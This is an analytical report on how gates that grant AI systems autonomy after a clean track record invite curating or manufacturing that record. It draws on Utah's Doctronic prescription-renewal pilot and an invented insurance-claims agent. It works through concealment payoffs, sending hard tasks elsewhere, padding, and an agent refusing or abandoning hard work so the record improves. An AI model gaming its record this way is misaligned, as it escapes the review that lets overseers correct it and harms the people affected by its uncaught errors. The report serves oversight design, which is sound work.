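# Incentives to curate or manufacture a clean record when an AI system's autonomy depends on it

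## How a system earns autonomy from its record

Some organisations let an AI system work with less human checking once it has completed enough tasks with few enough failures. The system's *track record* is the recorded count of its tasks and failures over a stated period. *Autonomy* means permission to act without a person approving each action first, and *review* means the checking of a system's plan or output by a person or an independent process. A *gate* is the rule that sets how much review is reduced for a given track record. The main reason for a gate is to save the time checkers would waste by reviewing a reliable system as closely as an unreliable one. However, those who gain from reduced review often also choose the tasks, define what counts as a failure and keep the count. The record can then make the system look more reliable than it is, sometimes without anyone intending it.

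### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

In October 2025 the state of Utah signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system handles requests to renew prescriptions. State law normally reserves that decision for licensed clinicians. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set such rules aside for a limited time so that a company can test a product, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) does so for twelve months, with one possible extension of up to twelve more. (The published copy still has "draft" in its title, but it carries the signatures.)

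The system may issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of medicines that a clinician has already prescribed. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. A patient proves their identity, photographs the old label or pill bottle, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. The system then either recommends the renewal or escalates the case to a physician.

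Review loosens in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician licensed in Utah checks every decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician checks every decision after the prescription goes out. From then on, physicians check 5 to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system.

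Press accounts disagree about the first threshold. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, relaying Politico, put it at 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The agreement says 250 patients in total, as does Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The drug list attached to the agreement has at least nine classes, so a count per class would have required at least 2,250 checked prescriptions, including 250 for eye drops and 250 for anticoagulants. A count of 250 patients doesn't guarantee that spread across classes. It also differs from a count of decisions, because one patient can renew several medicines. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many people come back almost immediately for a second prescription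 and some for a third.

The same article describes phase two as a 10% sample, but under the agreement, physicians check all renewals for the next 1,000 patients. The Office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the article may reflect a later version, or it may have mistakenly combined two phases. The state's April 2026 description is consistent with the signed agreement.

The agreement lists what Doctronic will measure in each phase but sets no score that the system must reach to advance. In phase one, Doctronic will measure the share of requests that the system approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how many prescriptions reach the pharmacy without a technical fault. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a human, and phase three adds customer satisfaction and speed. The condition for moving on, that phase one must show "consistent safety", appears in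 the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter to the state's medical licensing board. Eleven of the board's fourteen members had asked for an immediate suspension. The officials refused, saying that a physician was still approving every renewal. The 250 patients are therefore a minimum amount of evidence, and officials judge its quality.

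Utah has since reused the design. Physicians will check prescriptions from Nolla Health's acne app in advance for the first 100 patients and weekly after the fact for the next 400, then spot-check at least 10% a month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that August AI, a second company with a renewal service, will also move from advance to retrospective checking. HealthDay adds that August AI needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight.

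### What the first months showed

Doctronic reports monthly to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Each report gives the number of requests the system accepted and denied, the number of each that a physician reviewed, and the rate of agreement. It also includes observations from Doctronic's in-house physicians and redacted excerpts from a random sample of cases. The company must also pass on complaints and any adverse health outcome from a renewal that it "becomes aware" of. After about three months, the Office had received two monthly reports. According to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and the two sides had agreed to adjust the scope of data collection, starting with core safety measures and leaving economic and public-health outcomes for later.

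Results for the first five months came out in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, TechTarget reported. The system escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians considered 69% of those escalations right and 31% overly cautious. Per 1,000 requests, physicians therefore questioned about 65 recommendations and considered about 87 escalations unnecessary.

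The system's failure rate also depends on how failure is defined. When the first physician asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case, and Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. If that percentage refers to recommended renewals, as it seems to, the system's rate of questionable recommendations is 9% if one physician's doubt is enough and 3% if both must have doubts. The events are the same, and only the *counting rule* differs, which is the definition that decides which events are recorded as failures and what total they are divided by.

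There is a good argument for the 3%. Physicians disagree with one another, and in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, officials said that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. One physician's objection is therefore weak evidence of an error. But the second physician seems to have reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. A renewal that the first physician wrongly approved would not have been checked again, so the second review could lower the failure rate but not raise it. Both physicians also judged each case on the information the system had gathered, and would not easily notice a question it had failed to ask.

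Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data, so the record was kept by a party with a stake in the result. Nothing in the published material suggests that they or the company shaped the data, and the data sheet included both the 9% and the 3%. In March 2026 Stanford Law School noted that no independent evaluation was planned; the state later started one, along with a third-party validation of the reported data. No results of that review appear to be public. As far as published accounts show, the system has not yet earned any autonomy. In October 2026 Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, described a doctor still approving every recommendation before it reached the pharmacy. It is unclear whether this was because too few patients had gone through the system or because officials wanted better evidence.

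The system may also change. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overcautious cases. That would be a reasonable improvement, and fewer patients would wait for a physician. But some of the record would then come from a more cautious system than the one being considered for autonomy.

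### Curating and manufacturing a record

*Curating* a record means selecting or classifying real events so that the record misleads, without any false entry. A claims supervisor curates the record by sending awkward files to human colleagues during the period being counted, or by logging a wrong payment as a customer query. *Manufacturing* a record means creating false entries, or contriving successes that would not otherwise have occurred. The supervisor manufactures a record by entering fifty claims that nobody filed, or by feeding the system fifty real-looking claims whose answers it already has.

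The distinction matters mainly for detection. An auditor who compares entries with the underlying files will catch an invented claim, because it has no file. In a curated record, the same auditor can find every entry true, because the problem is in the cases that were sent elsewhere or filed under another heading. Finding those cases takes a second source, such as the full list of incoming work or a fresh judgement on what counts as an error. Contrived successes fall somewhere between invented claims and curated records, since the tasks took place and the files exist.

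A developer can limit a system to easier work without curating its record. Doctronic, for example, left injectable drugs off its list for safety reasons, and said so. Most people would want a new medical system to start cautiously on easier work. The resulting record supports conclusions about that work only, and it is misleading when someone offers it as evidence about harder work without mentioning the difference.

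### What a run without failures can prove

Suppose a record is entirely honest and contains no failures at all. How good must the system be? Let $p$ be its true failure rate, and suppose that the tasks are independent of each other. The chance of getting through $n$ tasks without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = -2.996$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

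$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the *rule of three*, if a system completes $n$ tasks with no failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$. That is about 1% after 300 tasks and 0.1% after 3,000. A system with a failure rate above $3/n$ would produce such a clean run less than one time in twenty. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below $3/n$, which would depend on prior beliefs about the system. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so one failure in 300 tasks moves it from 1% to nearly 1.6%.

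Utah's thresholds look modest by this measure. If physicians found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients, the upper bound on the share of patients who receive one would be 1.2%. If they found none among all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, it would be 0.24%. A fault that endangers one patient in a thousand would have a 78% chance of affecting no one in the first phase, leaving physicians nothing to find. This gives the state a reason to keep checking in phase three.

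The rule also assumes that someone notices every failure and records it as one, that the tasks in the run resemble the tasks to come, and that the length of the run was fixed beforehand, with no earlier run left out. If any of these assumptions is false, $3/n$ can be far too low, and a reader can't tell this from the record alone.

### From true failures to recorded ones

The *recorded failure rate* is the number of failures entered in the record divided by the number of tasks entered. A real failure reaches the record only if several things happen in turn. The system has to receive a task of the kind it gets wrong, and get it wrong. Someone has to detect the failure, the counting rule has to class it as a failure, and someone has to enter it. Over all classes of task $i$, the expected recorded rate is

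$$r = \sum_i w_i \, p_i \, d_i \, c_i \, e_i$$

where $w_i$ is the share of tasks in class $i$, $p_i$ the true failure probability in that class, $d_i$ the chance of detection, $c_i$ the chance that a detected failure counts as one under the rule, and $e_i$ the chance that a failure which counts is actually entered. The shares $w_i$ together make up the *task mix*. With perfect detection, an exhaustive counting rule and complete entry, the last three factors equal 1 and $r$ is the true failure rate for that mix.

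Only $p_i$ describes how good the system is. The other four factors describe the people and procedures around it, and lowering any of them improves the record as much as lowering $p_i$ by the same proportion. In Utah, the drug list and the escalation rules set $w_i$. Detection depends on what a physician can see in the information the system collected and, after dispatch, on whether a harmed patient complains. $c_i$ depends on whether the rule requires one doubtful physician or two, and $e_i$ depends on the monthly reports, which the company writes.

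The formula has no term for false alarms, where a reviewer marks good work as a failure. These raise the recorded failure rate and may account for some of the 9% in Utah. The formula also treats the factors as fixed, though a reviewer who has approved two hundred renewals in a row may well check the next one less carefully. It is still accurate enough to compare how much the different distortions matter, provided there is a definite gate to test them against.

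### A running example

The following case is invented, and its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic. A developer builds an AI agent that settles insurance claims. An insurer, the deploying organisation, puts it to work, and a claims team, the operator, runs it day to day. Of the incoming claims 80% are routine, and the agent gets 0.2% of those wrong. The other 20% are hard, with disputed liability or missing documents, and it gets 5% of those wrong. Its true failure rate is therefore

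$$0.8 \times 0.002 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.0116,$$

or 1.16%. The hard claims are a fifth of the work and account for 86% of the failures.

The insurer's gate is 300 tasks with no recorded failure. If the agent gets through, review falls from 100% of its decisions to 5%. By the rule of three, 300 clean tasks support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1%, and the agent, at 1.16%, is slightly worse than that. It ought to fail, and with honest recording it nearly always does. It can expect about three and a half failures in 300 claims, and its *pass probability*, the chance that a system with a given true failure rate satisfies the gate, is

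$$(1-0.0116)^{300} = 0.030,$$

or 3.0%. (This assumes that claims arrive at random. With exactly 240 routine and 60 hard claims the figure is 2.8%.)

The same gate treats other systems as follows, again with honest recording.

| True failure rate | Expected failures in 300 tasks | Pass probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 22% |
| 1.0% | 3.0 | 4.9% |
| 1.16% | 3.5 | 3.0% |
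| 2.0% | 6.0 | 0.2% |

The gate also rejects some good systems by chance. A system that fails once in a thousand tasks, less than a tenth of the claims agent's failure rate, is still rejected about a quarter of the time. Even an honest operator therefore has some reason to resent a single recorded failure.

The pass probability is also very sensitive to the recorded rate, because it shrinks roughly as $e^{-300r}$. Halving $r$ changes the probability to about its square root, so the agent's chance of passing rises from 3.0% to 17%. The result is the same whether the developer halved the agent's errors or the claims team noticed only half of them. Manufacturing a clean record reduces the number of real tests instead. If 100 of the 300 claims are staged so that the agent cannot get them wrong, it has only 200 chances to fail, and at the original error rate it passes 9.7% of the time.

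Once the agent passes, the insurer can find out less about its errors. The agent will make about 116 errors over the next 10,000 claims. Staff would check all of those decisions under full review, but will check only about six of them under 5% *retained review*, the random checking that continues after autonomy begins.

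## Why rewarding a good record with autonomy may distort it

The argument that a gate will distort the record it relies on has four premises.

1. Autonomy is valuable to whoever gains it.
2. The party that gains it influences the record.
3. Improving the record can cost less than improving the system.
4. Discovery is unlikely, or costs little when it happens.

If all four premises hold, a party that responds to incentives will put some of its effort into the record instead of the system, even if no one is unusually dishonest. But any of the premises can be false for a particular system.

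### Objections to the premises

Autonomy is valuable because checking is expensive. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study based partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, observe that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity also stays the same when agents produce more work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers relax approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". If the insurer in the running example handles 210,000 claims a year and spends $10 on each check, cutting review from 100% to 5% saves it about $2 million a year.

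The main objection is that an insurer pays for its agent's mistakes, which discourages it from seeking autonomy the agent doesn't deserve. At an error rate of 1.16%, the agent would make about 2,300 unchecked errors a year, and the insurer would save money only if the average error cost it less than about $860. The objection holds when errors are large and the insurer bears them, but an underpaid claimant who never complains costs the insurer nothing. Liability can also make records worse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, describes insurers and policyholders who prefer lawyers to safety engineers after an incident and hide forensic findings that might become evidence of negligence. The paper's evidence comes from cyber insurance, and it predicts the same for AI.

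Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that developers design their own evaluations to confirm that a system is ready for launch rather than to find as many failures as possible. They infer this from commercial incentives and don't compare internal with independent evaluations. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes a more direct influence over the record in AI code review, where the error rate comes from the same family of systems that would benefit from a low one. Discarding some of the system's claims about the code lowers the rate without fixing the system's behaviour.

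Professional ethics limits this influence. Doctronic's own physicians in Utah, for instance, supplied the data showing disagreement with 9% of the system's recommendations. But professional duty is better at preventing outright falsehood than at guiding a choice between two defensible counting rules. It also restrains only people. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents have no professional responsibility and don't respond to career or reputational incentives as employees do. If the insurer also uses software to log the failures, there will be no clerk who might refuse to leave one out.

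The example illustrates the third premise, about cost. The agent can expect three and a half failures in 300 claims. Halving that number honestly means making the agent much better at hard claims, while halving it on paper only means leaving out one or two events. A developer with many customers does have a reason not to falsify the record, since it could lose them all over one false record, while a real improvement goes on preventing errors for years. But honest failures damage a developer's reputation too. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents stopped paying to check a teammate that had built up a reliable record. After a single failure they checked more again, and trust returned more slowly than it had formed. The experiment didn't involve human buyers, but if they react similarly, a developer has a reason to hide its first failure as well as a reason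 to fear being caught.

Repeated dealings should make discovery more likely. A developer that reports every month, as Doctronic does, has to keep each false report consistent with later ones, and customers have time to complain. This works only if someone is monitoring the system. According to figures cited by Williams and Scurrell, fewer than half of organisations actively monitor their AI systems in production, and only 9% of small firms do. Of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, 9% have a plan for surveillance after deployment. None of these figures measures how much anyone conceals.

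### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

The psychologist Donald Campbell (1979) wrote in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to distort the process it is supposed to monitor. In Chicago, people trusted census counts more than vote counts, even though elaborate precautions protected the vote and few protected the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had long affected who got jobs, money and power, while census figures had affected very little until shortly before he wrote.

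Campbell's clearest case of a corrupted measure came from Texarkana, where schools paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the children the answers to specific questions on it. In this report's terms, they manufactured a record, since the pupils did answer correctly but only because they had been coached. An outside evaluator discovered the coaching. Campbell took such cases seriously but called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal".

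Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, put his law in a footnote to a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that a pattern in past statistics usually breaks down once someone uses it "for control purposes". In *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart calls the footnote jocular and describes the failure behind it. He had helped estimate a formula that predicted how much money people would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The Bank used it as one argument for lifting limits on bank lending in 1971. The banks then competed for deposits by offering much better interest rates, the money supply grew far faster than the formula implied, and the formula broke down within a couple of years of being estimated. Critics blamed lax monetary policy, but Goodhart attributes much of the failure to the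 banks' new freedom to compete.

Nobody in that story falsified anything. The regularity depended on the rules in force when economists collected the data, and Steele makes this point about the law in general. An error log can have the same problem. While staff keep the log for their own use, few recorded failures may well mean few actual failures. Once the decision to end review depends on the log, staff have new reasons to behave differently, so the old correlation is weaker evidence. Neither law specifies how large the effect is or when it is small.

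### Measured and unmeasured work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, supply some of those conditions. In their model a worker divides effort between tasks, and the employer may be able to measure only some of them. Let $t_1$ be effort on a measured task and $t_2$ effort on an unmeasured one. The employer sees $x = t_1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random error, and pays $\alpha x + \beta$. Here $\beta$ is a fixed wage and $\alpha$ is the strength of the reward. If the worker does some of both tasks and is indifferent to risk, the best reward is

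$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$, which comes from the worker's cost of effort, is how much unmeasured effort one more unit of measured effort displaces. The reward should therefore equal the value of the measured work minus the value of the work it displaces. When effort on one task makes the other easier, the ratio is negative and a stronger reward is better.

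In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a home builder, the homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail. For a fixed wage, the builder will willingly do a certain amount of work and divide it as the homeowner asks. If the builder cares only about total effort, any bonus for punctuality shifts all of that effort to finishing on time. They also assume that the job is worthless without attention to detail, so the best bonus is zero. They add in a note that the model can replace random error in the measure with the worker's ability to manipulate it. The employer then weakens the reward to balance the waste from manipulation against the genuine work the reward encourages.

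For an AI system, keeping the recorded failure rate low is the measured task, and the unmeasured tasks may include reporting near misses or stopping to ask when instructions are unclear. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) notes that common product metrics, such as the task completion rate, make an agent look worse when it asks more questions, even if every question was warranted. A developer who tunes an agent on those metrics therefore has a reason to make it ask less. The same paper reports that Rabanser and colleagues evaluated fourteen models over eighteen months and found unauthorised actions among the most persistent problems, even as accuracy rose substantially. That finding fits this explanation but doesn't show that the metrics caused the problem.

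The model applies only roughly to a gate, because a gate gives all of its reward at one threshold, while the worker's pay in the model rises steadily with the measure. The insurer also can't offer the equivalent of a fixed wage, because it needs some evidence before it reduces review. It could get closer to a fixed wage by relaxing review in small steps, so that less depends on any one count.

### When concealment pays

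A party that cares only about money will conceal failures when

$$(P_1 - P_0)\,V > q\,L.$$

The probability of passing is $P_0$ with honest recording and $P_1$ with concealment, and $V$ is the value of autonomy. The probability that concealment is discovered is $q$, and $L$ is the loss if it is.

In the running example, leaving out half the failures raises the agent's pass probability from 3.0% to 17.5%. Suppose autonomy is worth $2 million, the checking cost it saves in a year, and discovery costs $5 million in penalties and lost business. The expected gain from concealment is then $0.144 \times \$2$ million, or about $289,000, so concealment pays if the chance of discovery is below 5.8%. As the agent leaves out more failures, the gain grows more than proportionally.

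| Failures left out | Pass probability | Expected gain | Concealment pays if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 17.5% | $289,000 | 5.8% |
| Three quarters | 41.8% | $776,000 | 15.5% |
| All | 100% | $1,940,000 | 38.8% |

Someone willing to hide half the failures thus has a strong reason to hide the rest, unless each further omission greatly increases the risk of discovery. The incentive to hide a failure also grows later in the run. Suppose a single failure ends the run and the agent earns nothing. Hiding a failure on claim 10 is worth only about $68,000, since the agent will probably fail again before claim 300. Hiding one on claim 290 is worth about $1.8 million, and is profitable even if the chance of discovery is 35%.

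A real improvement that halved the agent's errors would raise the pass probability by 14.4 percentage points, the same as concealment. If the chance of discovery is 2%, concealment has an expected cost of $100,000. A real improvement costing $300,000 is then a more expensive way to pass the gate, although it also prevents errors afterwards.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) uses a similar condition for AI agents that give misleading reports, but assumes that an agent caught doing so both loses the gain and pays the penalty. If discovery also cancelled autonomy, the threshold in the example would fall from 5.8% to 5.4%. Counting the insurer's losses from uncaught errors could lower it more. If those losses were $1 million a year, autonomy would be worth half as much and the threshold would be 2.9%.

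Doubling the penalty would also halve the threshold, but only if auditors kept checking as often. They may check less, because audits cost money and a heavy penalty seems to make them less necessary. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a simple game in which a larger penalty for the audited party lowers the audit rate, while the rate of good behaviour depends only on the auditor's costs and benefits. Economists call this the paradox of penalties. The paper also cites laboratory experiments in which higher punishment reduced inspection, though offenders responded to penalties more than the theory predicts.

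### How autonomy removes its own check

The calculation so far treats the chance of discovery as fixed, which is reasonable for most rewards. A sales manager who inflates this year's figures may get a bonus, but the auditors come back next year and look just as hard. When the reward is autonomy, an AI system that succeeds with a false record then faces less of the checking that might have exposed it.

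Suppose that a year of full review would give the insurer a 50% chance of discovering that someone had left out failures. If full review continued whatever the result, none of the concealment in the table would pay. Now let review fall to 5% once the agent passes, and suppose that the chance of discovery falls in proportion, to 2.5%. Leaving out half the failures still doesn't pay, because the agent usually fails the gate anyway and stays under full review. Leaving out all of them guarantees that it passes. The expected loss drops from $2.5 million to $125,000, against a gain of $1.94 million. The reward thus protects the most thorough concealment best. (This ignores the chance that someone notices the omissions during the 300 claims themselves, which presumably rises with the number hidden.)

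Later errors are also weak evidence against the earlier record. Under 5% review, staff check about 500 of the next 10,000 claims and can expect to find about six errors. They would expect to find five if the agent's true error rate were 1%, which is about what a clean run of 300 can support. Full review would check all 10,000 claims.

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses a mathematically similar problem. A language model states how much each factor influenced its answer, and an auditor can test only some of the factors. If the auditor divides the tests in proportion to stated importance, a model that reports no important factors escapes these tests entirely. The paper's remedy is a minimum level of auditing that doesn't depend on the report. Continued review serves the same purpose when a gate grants autonomy based on a system's record, provided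 that a good record can't reduce the review to zero. Rewarding a good record with lighter inspection can even encourage honesty if losing that reward is a large enough penalty, as in Harrington's enforcement model, where firms comply partly to avoid being placed in a closely inspected group.

### Developers, deploying organisations and operators

The $2 million and the $5 million are each divided among more than one party, and people act on their own share. The developer's main motive is sales. It can show a clean record at one insurer to every other insurer, so a single pass may be worth far more to it than one contract. But it could lose all of those customers if someone discovers that the record was distorted, so a large developer may be more careful than a start-up that has no other customers to lose.

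The deploying organisation wants to save labour, and the saving may grow as the system improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. An insurer with an accurate agent must therefore either pay more for checks that rarely find anything or accept careless ones. The insurer also bears some of the consequences of errors, which gives it a stronger interest than the developer in an accurate record, but the manager who promised its board a $2 million saving may not share that interest.

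Operators have smaller sums at stake, and their motives conflict. Recording a failure may bring an investigation, extra work and blame. Passi and Singh warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", people who absorb responsibility for failures that others shaped. For example, a claims handler who approved an agent's wrong payment has to report their own mistake along with the agent's. A bonus can be another reason to leave failures out, though not always a strong one. If a handler would get $10,000 for passing the gate and could lose a job worth $100,000, leaving out half the failures pays only if the chance of discovery is below 1.4%. Some operators, however, would lose their jobs if the agent became autonomous, so they may record doubtful cases as failures and make the agent look worse than it is.

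### How a record can drift with nobody lying

The inequality describes people who weigh the odds and decide to conceal failures, but much distortion may occur without such a decision. Suppose the claims team rechecks only recorded failures, as Doctronic's reviewers seem to have done with questioned renewals, and the second reviewer reasonably reclassifies half of them as late paperwork or unclear instructions. The agent's pass probability then rises exactly as much as if someone had deliberately left out half the failures.

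The gate can also select for lenient recording without changing anyone's behaviour. Suppose many teams have identical agents, but half the teams record every failure and the other half have always recorded only one in two. About 85% of the agents that pass will come from the lenient teams. An insurer that studies its successful agents will then mostly be studying teams that under-record failures. A penalty for concealment would do little here, since nobody believes they are concealing anything.

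Reviewers can also make the record less accurate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites work by Athey and colleagues showing that people may put less effort into gathering information when an AI usually makes the decision. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI erodes the skills that oversight requires. In both cases, fewer failures reach the record even though everyone honestly reports what they see.

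*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies an older theory of such drift to AI companies. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance from the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had openly documented erosion of the seals in the shuttle's boosters, but each safe return seemed to confirm that the erosion was acceptable. The managers who approved the last launch sincerely believed that it was safe. Barkett and colleagues contrast these managers with the "amoral calculator", the kind of person the inequality describes, who knowingly breaks a safety rule because doing so is advantageous.

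They name four causes of drift: pressure to deliver, false assurance from past success, organisational divisions that stop information from spreading, and overseers who gradually lose their independence. A gate can turn false assurance into a formal rule by reducing checking after a run without recorded failures. A run of 300 honest successes is real evidence, within the limits of the rule of three. The danger is that people will count the absence of visible trouble as success without asking who was looking for it.

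Barkett and colleagues have stronger evidence for their theory than they have about AI. They study the loss of *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which they chose because investigators had documented them thoroughly. All three cases ended in disaster, so they can show how drift works but not how often it leads to harm. The researchers also cite a review of thirty-three studies that found similar patterns in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. For AI, they point to signs such as the departures of safety researchers and revisions to companies' safety policies, but they acknowledge that these signs also fit organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. They call their contribution mainly conceptual, and they don't examine any AI system's task records.

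They propose checking whether a company's policy revisions follow new safety information, which would suggest learning, or competitive events, which would suggest drift. An insurer could test its counting rule the same way, by checking whether each change came after a newly discovered kind of error or shortly before the agent was due to pass the gate.

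## Giving the system the easy tasks

A claims team can accept the counting rule, record every failure honestly, and still improve the agent's record by influencing which claims the agent handles. *Selection of tasks* means giving a system a different mix of tasks during the counting period than it will have once it is autonomous.

In the running example, the agent fails on 0.2% of routine claims and 5% of hard ones. If the team gives it only routine claims, the chance that it gets through 300 of them without a failure is

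$$(1-0.002)^{300} = 0.548,$$

or 55%, compared with 3.0% on the full mix. The team needs about 375 incoming claims to find 300 routine ones, and human colleagues settle the other 75. Once the agent has passed, the insurer gives it everything, and its failure rate rises to 1.16%, nearly six times the rate during the trial.

Milder selection also helps the agent.

| Hard claims among those the agent handles | Failure rate | Pass probability |
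|---|---|---|
| 20% (the full mix) | 1.16% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 0.68% | 13% |
| 5% | 0.44% | 27% |
| None | 0.20% | 55% |

Halving the share of hard claims more than quadruples the pass probability. Hiding every failure would raise it further, but someone would have to falsify the record. A careful manager might send a difficult claim to an experienced colleague anyway, so the team can justify each decision and may not notice that together the decisions raise the system's chance of passing.

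### How a system ends up with easier work

The simplest method is to sort claims by expected difficulty and send the hard ones elsewhere before the agent sees them. A team leader can judge difficulty from the claim form, or software can predict which claims the agent will get wrong. The sorting is crude. The agent settles 95% of hard claims correctly, so it would have succeeded on most of the claims sent elsewhere.

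Human takeovers just before a failure remove failures from the record far more precisely than sorting does. Under full review, someone checks each decision and may see a mistake coming. Suppose a handler takes over nine in ten of the claims the agent is about to get wrong, and the record covers only claims the agent finished. The handler removes about three claims in 300, and the pass probability rises to 71%. Sorting removes a fifth of all claims, yet the pass probability reaches only 55%. The takeovers help the claimants, who get the right payment. But a record that leaves them out misleads the insurer, because after the agent passes, nobody will be watching most of its claims to catch such mistakes.

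The agent can also remove hard tasks itself, by refusing them or abandoning them halfway. If the record includes only completed claims, it omits an abandoned claim even if the agent has already sent the claimant a wrong letter. A developer can make the agent refuse more claims by raising the confidence it needs before it settles one, and can lower that threshold later.

Padding leaves the hard tasks in the record but dilutes them with trivial ones. The agent passes 17% of the time if half of the 300 entries are change-of-address requests that it can't get wrong, and 70% of the time if nine-tenths are. The team could also log each claim as five tasks, such as reading the form and checking the policy. The 300 tasks would then cover only 60 claims, and the agent would pass half the time.

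Padding is more effective when a gate sets a maximum failure rate. Four failures in 300 claims is 1.3%, over a 1% limit, but completing another 200 trivial tasks would lower the rate to 0.8%. The insurer's gate allows no failures, so trivial tasks can't make up for one that has already happened. Padding counts as curating if the tasks are real customers' requests and as manufacturing if they are invented.

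### Honest limits and honest escalation

Giving an agent only easier work is honest if its autonomy is limited to that work. Suppose the insurer lets the agent settle only routine claims on its own, after it has handled 300 of them without a failure. Of the next 10,000 incoming claims, the agent settles about 8,000 and makes about 16 errors, and people continue to handle the other 2,000. A sales brochure would still be misleading if it described the record as "300 claims" without saying that they were routine. If the insurer later wants to include hard claims, it needs a separate record for them. With a failure rate of 5%, the agent would handle 300 hard claims without a failure about once in five million attempts.

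A system that passes doubtful cases to a person is harder to judge, because escalation removes difficult tasks from the system's own results. Doctronic's system escalated 28% of requests, which is better than guessing. Counting every escalation as a failure would encourage developers to make their systems guess, but leaving escalations out would let developers improve the record by having their systems escalate more.

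Suppose the claims agent escalates honestly, passing on nine in ten of the hard claims both before and after it passes the gate. Of every 100 incoming claims, it settles 80 routine and two hard ones. It fails on 0.32% of those it settles, and it passes the gate 39% of the time. With autonomy, it makes about 26 errors per 10,000 incoming claims, which matches its true failure rate in the trial, so the improvement is real.

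Now suppose the developer relaxes the rule after the agent passes, so that the agent escalates only half of the hard claims. Staff handle fewer escalations, but the agent makes about 66 errors per 10,000 incoming claims. To detect the change, the insurer needs to know what share of claims the agent escalated during the trial and what share it escalates now. The insurer also needs the share to judge whether the agent is useful, since an agent that escalated everything would never fail.

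### Choosing trainees who will find jobs

The US government had a similar problem with job training. Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, more than 620 local agencies trained poor people, and the government judged the agencies partly on how many trainees had jobs afterwards. Courty, Kim and Marschke (2008), in *Curbing cream-skimming*, explain that agencies received a modest budget increase if they did well against a set standard and risked sanctions if they did badly. In many states, most of the award depended simply on meeting the standard, which made it similar to a gate. Agencies could serve only 1 to 3% of eligible people, so they had many candidates to choose from when deciding whom to train.

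Economists call this kind of choice *cream skimming* or *creaming*. Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond (1993), in *The Effect of Creaming on Placement Rates under the Job Training Partnership Act*, measured it by comparing trainees in Tennessee with the eligible population, using a national household survey. The agencies placed 71% of their trainees in jobs. The study estimates that the rate would have been about 62% if trainees had been chosen at random from the eligible population. Agencies especially avoided people with poor education or poor health. *Reality or Illusion*, a working paper that models selection and job placement together, also found that agencies avoided eligible people who hadn't finished high school.

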